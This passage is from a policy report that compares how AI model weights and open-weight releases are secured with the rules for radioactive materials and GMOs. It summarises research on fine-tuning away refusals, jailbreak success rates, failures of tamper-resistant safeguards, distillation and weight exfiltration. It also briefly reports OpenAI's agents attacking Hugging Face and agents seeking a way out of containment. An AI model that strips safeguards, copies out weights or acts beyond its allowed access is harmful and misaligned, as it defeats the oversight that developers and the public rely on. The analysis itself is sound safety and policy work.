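The limit is also useless if nobody notices the copying. Nearly eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and its discovery of the attack on Hugging Face. At 10 gigabytes a day, about 550 gigabytes could have left in that time, more than twice the size of the compressed file. An insider with access to the machines might not need the network, since a pocket-sized drive can hold the full terabyte.

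Some of a developer's most valuable secrets take up very little data. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies threaten current encryption, as Faisal reports. A description of such a discovery might fit into a megabyte. A thief copying out data at a steady 10 gigabytes a day would have it in about nine seconds.

### When nothing is missing

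Companies that handle nuclear material look for theft partly by bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Copying model weights removes nothing, so the weekly check that the NRC wants to drop would always find zero missing and could not detect the theft. Developers have to rely on records of who opened the file and how much data was sent out, but an intruder with enough access may be able to change those records. Keeping them on a separate system that the people and programs being monitored cannot edit is safer.

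Dividing up the stock doesn't protect model weights as it does hazardous materials. A firm can take its iridium and cobalt out of category 2 by putting them behind separate barriers, since a thief who got past one barrier would reach only part of the total. If a developer keeps copies of a model in 20 data centres, a thief could steal the whole model from any of them. Every data centre therefore needs the same protection, and the model's security depends on the least secure one.

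Police plan their response at a site with radioactive material for a thief who is there in person. A cyber attack could unlock a door at a nuclear plant, but somebody would still have to carry the plutonium out. Someone who steals model weights may do so from another country. In that case, armed officers sent to the building would find no intruder, so the useful response is to cut the connection before the copy is complete, probably automatically.

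If the authorities recover a stolen capsule of radioactive material intact, the danger is over. Even if they do not, some materials soon become much weaker. Iridium-192, with a half-life of 74 days, loses about 97% of its activity in a year, while caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, loses only about 2%. Stolen model weights do not weaken over time, and if the police seize the thief's drive, they cannot be sure that it held the only copy. Reporting the theft quickly is still useful because other companies and governments can prepare for what the model can do.

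The rules on staff carry over to model weights much better, because they do not depend on whether the object is a capsule of hazardous material or a file. A developer can investigate people before giving them access, limit access to those who need it, and remove it promptly when someone changes jobs.

### Known leaks and thefts

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder breaking into a leading AI company and stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because the victim might not know about it or might have commercial or national security reasons to keep quiet.

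The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who were allowed to have a copy. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies to verify a buyer's licence before handing over a radioactive source, but a similar check would not have prevented either leak, because the recipients were already approved.

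Insiders have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres. He pasted confidential material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took no model weights. As an employee he had legitimate access, and the files were small, so a limit on outbound data would probably not have stopped him.

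### Distillation

A competitor can acquire many of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. It sends the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on another company's model without permission.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of distilling leading American models, Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The accusation concerns six firms and the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000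 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

These figures show why distillation is hard to stop. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. If each answer took up 6 kilobytes, all 16 million would total less than 100 gigabytes, or less than a tenth of a 1-terabyte weights file, and they would have left by the same route that paying customers use.

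Limits on individual accounts are therefore not enough, and developers look for patterns across many accounts. In February Anthropic described stricter identity checks for some kinds of account, an exchange of technical information with other AI companies, and software that searches traffic for signs of distillation. Developers can also hide a model's chain of thought, because another model learns much more from worked reasoning than from a bare answer. This protection can fail too. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in the way OpenAI condensed long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another and could have made distillation cheaper.

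The allegations come from the US government and from competitors of the accused firms, both of which have an interest in the outcome. Even if every exchange took place as Anthropic described, the number of exchanges does not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude. The Chinese companies also have skilled researchers and can draw on a great deal of published work. Distillation also copies less of a model than stealing its weights does, because the new model learns only from the answers it has seen and may do badly on subjects the questions did not cover.

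The main safety concern is that dangerous abilities could pass to a model whose developer has not added comparable safeguards. The original developer can close the accounts and stop further copying, but it cannot control a model that has already learned from the answers. Better protection of the weights would not help, because a developer at level 5 would be as exposed to distillation as one at level 1 if both sold the same answers to the same customers.

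## Misuse and modification once others can use or hold a model

Large-scale distillation takes thousands of accounts and a company that can train models. Most people who want harmful help from a model need far less, and may only have to find the right wording for a question or download a copy that someone has already altered. Their options depend mainly on whether they can send the model requests, train it further, or hold its weights.

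### Three kinds of access

An ordinary user of a hosted model can try jailbreaks, or split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), skilled attackers still got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A patient attacker would therefore get through eventually, but a developer that keeps records has a good chance of noticing the failures first and closing the account.

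When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the developer trains a private version on the customer's examples and keeps it on its own servers.

| Access | What a third party can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to a hosted model | Ask questions, try jailbreaks, divide a harmful project into small requests | Choose its customers, read requests, add filters, replace the model, close accounts |
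| Fine-tuning of a hosted model | Also change how a private version behaves | Also inspect the training data, test the private version and delete it |
| The weights | Remove refusals and filters, add abilities, attach other software, republish the result | Offer a new version, which holders may ignore |

A customer with fine-tuning access therefore shares one of the four controls, the power to change the model, while an operator that publishes the weights gives up all four.

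### How little it takes to remove refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten examples designed to compromise the models' safety training were enough to do so, and on OpenAI's service this cost less than $0.20, as Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its record format may make it less safe without noticing.

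Refusal training is fragile because it mostly affects whether a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and compliance separately in Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They used harmless multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology to test knowledge, and openly dangerous requests to test compliance. They then fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers and repeated the tests.

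The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Their knowledge hardly changed. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two results to estimate how much dangerous help a model would actually give:

effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

The largest model answered about 85% of the knowledge questions correctly. At 5% compliance it would score 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04, and at 95% it would score about 0.81. The smallest model, which answered about 55% correctly, would go from 0.03 to 0.52. The safeguarded models look almost equally safe, but the gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions grows with the model's size because a larger model has more knowledge to give once it stops refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

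The product is only a rough estimate, since a model that can answer harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. It probably also overstates the small models' ability. On this biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so an accuracy of 55% may reflect little knowledge.

Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another technique, which needs no training, removed refusals with almost no loss of quality.

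### Whether hosted fine-tuning is just as dangerous

Gomes argues from Qi and colleagues' results that restricting open weights would not fix the underlying weakness. The same ten examples worked on a hosted model, and most commercial developers offer some form of fine-tuning. On this view, a ban on publishing weights would also push users towards unsupervised providers.

The argument is right about the first step of the attack. Inspecting the training data can also fail, because attackers can hide a small amount of harmful material among harmless examples, or write examples that a data filter doesn't recognise as harmful. A developer that relied on this check alone would be very vulnerable to these attacks.

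But the customer still has to use the altered model on the developer's servers. The developer can check the model's answers with a separate filter that fine-tuning does not change, test the private version before switching it on, and delete it if something goes wrong. It can also stop offering fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed defences that act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, but these require a host that controls the process. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that nobody can enforce these defences on a published model.

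The customer also has no model file to pass on. They could resell access or train another model on the altered model's answers, but both would produce traffic that the developer can see. Gomes gives a good reason to include fine-tuning services in a hosted model's safety plan, but doesn't show that hosted models are as hard to control as published ones.

### Safeguards meant to survive tampering

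A developer that can't supervise a published model could try to build in safeguards that are hard to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method called TAR as the first to withstand rigorous attack. Later evidence has been discouraging.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and convincing help. They then kept the highest harm score among the results where tampering lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74. Most had 8 billion weights or fewer, but larger ones were also vulnerable, with scores of 0.86 to 0.93 in a few trials on models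 with 32 billion and 70 billion weights.

TAR lowered the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12, but even before any attack, it also cut the model's score on the general test from roughly 45% to about 18%. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly with one and had no effect on the other two.

Their results also help explain why earlier reports were so optimistic. Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and many have reported that their defences resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist several hundred steps.

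How well a defence works depends heavily on the strength of the attack. A defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker used at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Against a full-strength attack, no tested version of Booster brought any model's score below 0.82. The full-strength result matters for a safety plan because someone who holds the weights doesn't have to keep to the weaker attack's limits.

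Tests can also overstate the danger of an altered model. When Hossain and colleagues trained one model for maximum compliance and ignored its other abilities, its general score fell from 59% to 18%. The model complied with almost any request but may have been too damaged to be much practical help. A useful test has to check both whether the altered model will answer and whether the answer is any good.

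### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start, so that removing its refusals reveals less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the main training data, including many harmless documents. In a milder version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

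O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the other defences in the study could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

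This is the best result so far for a published model, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. A criminal group or a state could spend thousands of times more.

Filtering was also a weak defence when the user supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models harder to exploit in this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

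The team observes that someone who can find a dangerous document can also read it without a model, so the model may add little help. That is reasonable for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. It does not settle whether a filtered model could explain a difficult paper to a novice who would not understand it alone, which is probably the more worrying case.

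OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without the reduction. The two results are compatible because a model may learn nearly as much from half of the documents on a subject as from all of them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science but may depend heavily on how the developer does it, and they doubt that it works for simpler behaviour such as offensive language. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because defending a computer takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

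### Assessing the most dangerous version

Under Seveso III, a chlorine company counts the largest quantity likely to be on its site, even if the site currently holds less. The equivalent for a published model is the most dangerous version that other people could realistically make from it. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it.

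*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss before publishing the model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, its researchers trained away the model's refusals, then trained one version to do biology with the help of web searches and another on 264 hacking exercises.

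On one biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while an altered version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have shown no danger here.

On the biology tests, the altered model generally did no better than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The version altered for hacking improved very little, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI also found that other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most biology tests, and it decided to publish the model.

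OpenAI tested its own model against its own threshold, although an outside group, SecureBio, helped run some of the tests and also found the altered model about level with o3. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum capability, because they had limited training data, used basic tools and did not try to restore the biology documents OpenAI had removed. Outsiders can keep working on the same weights for years with better tools and methods, so a worst case estimated at release can become too low.

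Comparing a new model only with those already available can also miss risk that builds up across releases. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, but a long series of such releases can still reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

Few developers seem to have tested their models with the safeguards removed. In July 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta or Alibaba had done so, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations at all. The companies may have done more in private, but outsiders could not check.

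### One skilled actor and many users

Wallace and colleagues' imaginary attacker needs money and expertise, but misuse of this kind isn't limited to the few people who have both, because the attacker has to do the work only once. They can post the altered weights online, and other people can download and run them without knowing how to remove a safeguard. If the work cost $1 million and 10,000 people used the result, the cost would be $100 per user, though the users would normally pay nothing.

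The case for safeguards that only make tampering harder is weaker when a model's weights are published, because the first person to remove the safeguards can share the modified model with everyone. A stronger lock on a chlorine store, by contrast, helps against every thief, since each one has to break it. Casper and colleagues think safeguards can do no more than make tampering harder, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any of them. Delaying tampering is still useful if the delay lasts until the model is out of date, or if the few people able to remove the safeguards don't want to share the result.

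People already share modified models on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

The main practical limits on using a model stripped of its safeguards are the computers needed to run the largest models and the practical skills the user needs. Someone who learns a laboratory method from a model still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it. Hacking does not have this second barrier, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself.

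Some models have safeguards so weak that users hardly need to remove them. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, can build complete software attacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison is not neutral. They also note that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

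*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an example of what misuse can cost. In controlled experiments, GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that let an attacker read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords.

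### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best hosted models are still more capable than the best open-weight ones. A developer's filters and account checks can keep a new ability from people who would misuse it for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind. After that, a model with similar abilities is available without those controls.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind hosted models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two types of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. The second is a series of attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about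 20 hours. AISI compared each open-weight model with the earliest hosted models that had performed about as well.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in the study, matched hosted models released four months earlier. In the long attack, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable hosted models.

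Other researchers have used different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines hacking tests into an index for the research group Epoch AI, which published the result in October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete, while Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability.

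| Measure | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | July | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | September | Open-weight models generally | About 4.4 months |
| Index of hacking tests (Barry) | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
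| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

Barry's longer estimate does not show that the lag in hacking has grown since July, because the two estimates use different tests. Raschka's figures also depend on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day for every day without a stronger open-weight release.

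AISI's simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results do not show how a model would fare against a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and may have slightly underestimated them. The hosted models in these comparisons were all already available to the public or selected customers. Developers may have reached the same level earlier with private models, which would give them more time to warn others and prepare.

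The lag matters more when abilities improve quickly. In August 2025, the hacking version of gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. A year later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, and a company that had planned only for the open-weight models of 2025 would have been badly unprepared.

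## Contained use and deliberate release of genetically modified organisms

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Biotechnology companies face a similar problem, because a genetically modified organism (GMO) that leaves the laboratory may breed, spread and cross borders. The European Union therefore has one law for the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms and another for the deliberate release of GMOs.

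### Contained use

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers work with genetically modified micro-organisms, including viruses and cultured cells, when measures are used to limit their contact with people and the environment. Before starting, the user assesses the risks and assigns the work to one of four classes, each with its own level of containment.

| Class | Risk | What the user needs before starting |
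|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | One notification when the premises are first used |
| 2 | Low | A further notification, and usually a wait of 45 days if the premises are new to this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Written consent, which can take 45 to 90 days |
| 4 | High | Written consent, on the same timetable, with the strictest containment |

If the right class is unclear, the user must apply the stricter measures unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for lighter ones.

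Work needs an emergency plan if a containment failure could seriously endanger the environment or people outside the building. The authorities must ensure that organisations an accident could affect receive information about the plan without having to ask. After an accident, the user must immediately report what happened, which organisms escaped and in what quantity, and what it has done in response.

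### Deliberate release

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) covers intentional releases without such containment. Under its "step by step" principle, a company may reduce containment and enlarge the release only if results from earlier steps indicate that the next one can go ahead. A new crop might move from a greenhouse to a small plot, then to larger trials and finally to farms.

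For a field trial, the company sends the national authority an environmental risk assessment, a description of the proposed planting site, and plans for monitoring the organism, controlling it and responding to an emergency. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for information, and the company cannot plant without written consent. If new risks emerge, the company must act on them at once and inform the authority, which can suspend or end the trial.

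The company needs a separate consent to sell the organism, and must first have completed satisfactory field tests in ecosystems the organism could affect. One country's authority has 90 days to write an assessment, after which the other countries and the European Commission have 60 days to object. Consent lasts at most ten years. The company must also label the product and follow a plan for monitoring both expected and unforeseen effects, while governments ensure that the product is traceable at every stage of marketing. Under a safeguard clause, a country with new evidence of a risk can provisionally restrict or ban the product on its own territory.

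These rules are much less useful once an organism has spread. The directive's preamble states that the effects of a release may be irreversible and calls for ways to make GMOs easier to control or retrieve if a severe risk appears. Because this is only an aspiration, many of the legal duties apply before the release.

### The 2026 law on new genomic techniques

The EU has recently relaxed these rules for some plants. Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 17 June 2026, divides plants made with newer methods, such as gene editing, into two categories (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

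Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GMO rules, with some adaptations. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so July 2028 at the earliest. It does not create an easier route for farm animals or micro-organisms.

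### StarLink maize

In two American cases, people detected the spread of a modified plant fairly well, but their success in reversing it differed greatly. StarLink maize produced an insecticidal protein, Cry9C. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use, because the protein broke down slowly in digestion tests and might cause allergies in people. In 2000 farmers grew StarLink on roughly 350,000 acres, less than 0.5% of the country's maize area.

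In September 2000, a laboratory working for environmental and consumer groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products. The developer, Aventis, gave up its approval and paid to divert the remaining harvest to feed and industrial use. The gene had also reached the seed of other maize varieties, and the government offered up to $20 million to buy back contaminated seed. Federal health officials tested blood from 17 people who had reported reactions and found no evidence of allergy to the Cry9C protein. By 2008 the protein had almost disappeared from the grain supply, and the EPA advised that routine testing could stop.

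This reversal was fairly successful, although it could not recover the maize that people had already eaten. It took more than seven years, even though maize hardly survives without farmers, a cheap test could identify the protein, and almost nobody wanted to keep the seed.

The approval failed because it depended on a restriction that few people could enforce after the harvest. Feed maize and food maize look alike and pass through the same silos. The EU later required any company whose crop is likely to end up in both food and feed to get approval for both together.

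### Creeping bentgrass in Oregon

Creeping bentgrass is a perennial grass used on golf greens. Scotts and Monsanto developed a version that survives the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2002 growers planted about 400 acres of it in central Oregon, inside a control district of some 11,000 acres. The following year, EPA researchers found that its pollen had fertilised other bentgrass plants up to 21 km away. Wind also scattered seed from the harvested crop.

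The growers took the fields out of production in 2003, and Scotts tried to remove the escaped plants. Three years later, researchers tested 585 bentgrass plants in the area, and 62% were resistant to glyphosate. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty for breaking the conditions of its trials. In 2010 people found resistant plants in eastern Oregon, across the Snake River from trial fields in Idaho. The grass was a nuisance in irrigation ditches, and glyphosate, the obvious herbicide to use, did not kill it.

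Scotts never sold the grass, but the field trial was already too large to stop. A field trial should reveal a problem while the release is still small enough to stop. Monitoring measured how far the pollen had travelled but could not help Scotts find every seedling. Anyone who releases a hazard in stages therefore has to check whether the early stages can be reversed.

### Where each stage of an AI model fits

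These two sets of rules can be matched to the ways in which a developer supplies a model.

| Stage of an AI model | Closest position under the GMO rules | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Contained use | An agent can look for a way out |
| Hosted access | Contained use, with the public receiving only the product | The answers can be harmful in themselves |
| Vetted access | Supply to another contained laboratory | An approved user may leak the weights, if it receives them |
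| Published weights | Placing on the market | The whole world can obtain copies at once |

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 would surely have belonged in one of the higher classes, because the company had switched off its filters to measure how well its models could hack. A laboratory would have needed consent before starting class 3 or 4 work, and bodies that an accident could seriously affect would have known about its emergency plan. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the attack ended.

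Hosted access to an AI model resembles the production of human insulin. Drug companies make insulin with genetically modified micro-organisms, which stay in the factory's tanks while the insulin goes to patients. A hosted model's weights similarly stay with the operator while its answers go to users, although some of those answers may be dangerous.

Under vetted access, approved partners may either use a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can end their access at any time, or download the weights. After a download, the model is only as secure as the least careful partner, as the LLaMA leak showed. The European Union does not count a comparable transfer of genetically modified organisms as marketing if the recipient will use them only under strict containment.

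The rules on marketing apply whenever a company makes a GMO available to third parties, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". If the same rules covered model weights, a free download would need the same consent as a sale.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published guidance on releasing the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Lab, and examines which of its measures stop working when the developer gives up control.

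For a model of intermediate risk, the general framework relies on checking customers' identities, restricting requests and answers, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. These measures all require the developer to control users' access to the model. The developer loses that control when it publishes the weights, so Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for published models than for hosted ones.

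The threshold depends on four considerations: where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Developers judge this without a formula, and may reach different conclusions about the same model. Their judgement places the model in one of three zones.

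| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others remove the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional measures | Restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model or admitting vetted researchers |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

If the developer intends to publish a model, the yellow zone can only be temporary, because the zone's limits end with publication. Waiting reduces the risk only if something changes in the meantime, such as defenders fixing the flaws that the model can find. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can offer only responses that someone other than the developer would carry out.

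*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends several tiers of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety and the context of the release. Both proposals improve on treating publication as a yes-or-no question. But a developer that applies them voluntarily still decides how much evidence is enough, whereas a biotechnology company has to convince a public authority.

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework leaves out the risk of losing control of a model that acts by itself, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse. That seems too confident, because OpenAI stopped its agents by ending runs on its own computers, and the developer of a published model could not end runs on other people's computers.

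### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a staged release before the framework appeared. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model first in controlled settings, and wider hosted access followed. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

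Z.ai explains in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the delay was due to the model's hacking skill, which had grown faster than the company expected. Baptista and Chen reported the comparison with Mythos 5, a Claude model that Anthropic supplied only to vetted organisations.

| Z.ai's test results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
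| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed the release of weights for safety reasons before. The framework, which Concordia AI later wrote with Z.ai, uses this release as an example of good practice.

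The order of the steps was sensible, since each gave more people access than the one before and only the last was irreversible. The timetable is harder to defend. An EU authority has 90 days to consider a single field trial, while Z.ai allowed about two weeks for a model it considered unusually dangerous and announced the expected publication date before the evaluation was complete. Z.ai may have been willing to wait longer, but a step-by-step release works only if a bad result would stop the next step.

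Z.ai's main safeguards were screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Only the refusals come with the weights, and Anthropic's researchers bypassed the model's safeguards in most of their tests. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

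A period of hosted access is also an imperfect field trial. An agricultural trial uses the same plant that farmers will later grow. Z.ai's partners tested the model in controlled settings, but a criminal with the weights can remove the refusals, add other software and try as often as they like. A better trial would include versions that testers had made more dangerous, like those OpenAI tested before it published gpt-oss.

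The GLM-5.3 licence adds little control. It allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The review requirement covers some of the largest cloud companies but not a small hosting firm or a criminal group with its own servers.

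Hardware is a more practical barrier. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, or only about 2.3 bits for each of the model's 753 billion weights. An ordinary laptop doesn't have that much memory, although anyone with enough money can rent a machine that does. Hugging Face's page for the model has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Some of those downloads may be repeats by the same user, but the weights clearly can no longer be recalled.

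### What openness is worth

Publishing the weights has benefits besides research, lower cost and privacy. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself. People can adapt a model to languages that a large company would neglect, or run it where the internet is unreliable. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread power beyond a few rich companies and countries. AISI adds that users can rely on a published model because its developer cannot alter or withdraw it. The same loss of control makes a dangerous release permanent.

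Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. It has offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and argues that advanced defensive tools should not belong to a few closed providers.

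These examples support openness to different degrees. Hugging Face needed a model it could run without another company's filters. Z.ai could scan other people's software on its own servers without publishing anything, so the flaws it found are evidence that the model is useful, but weaker evidence that the weights had to be public.

### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue that critics should look at marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what people could already do. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported broad agreement that this was the right way to judge openness. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody while depriving honest users of it. The EU's new law on gene-edited plants is based on similar reasoning, since it relaxes the rules for plants that conventional breeding could have produced.

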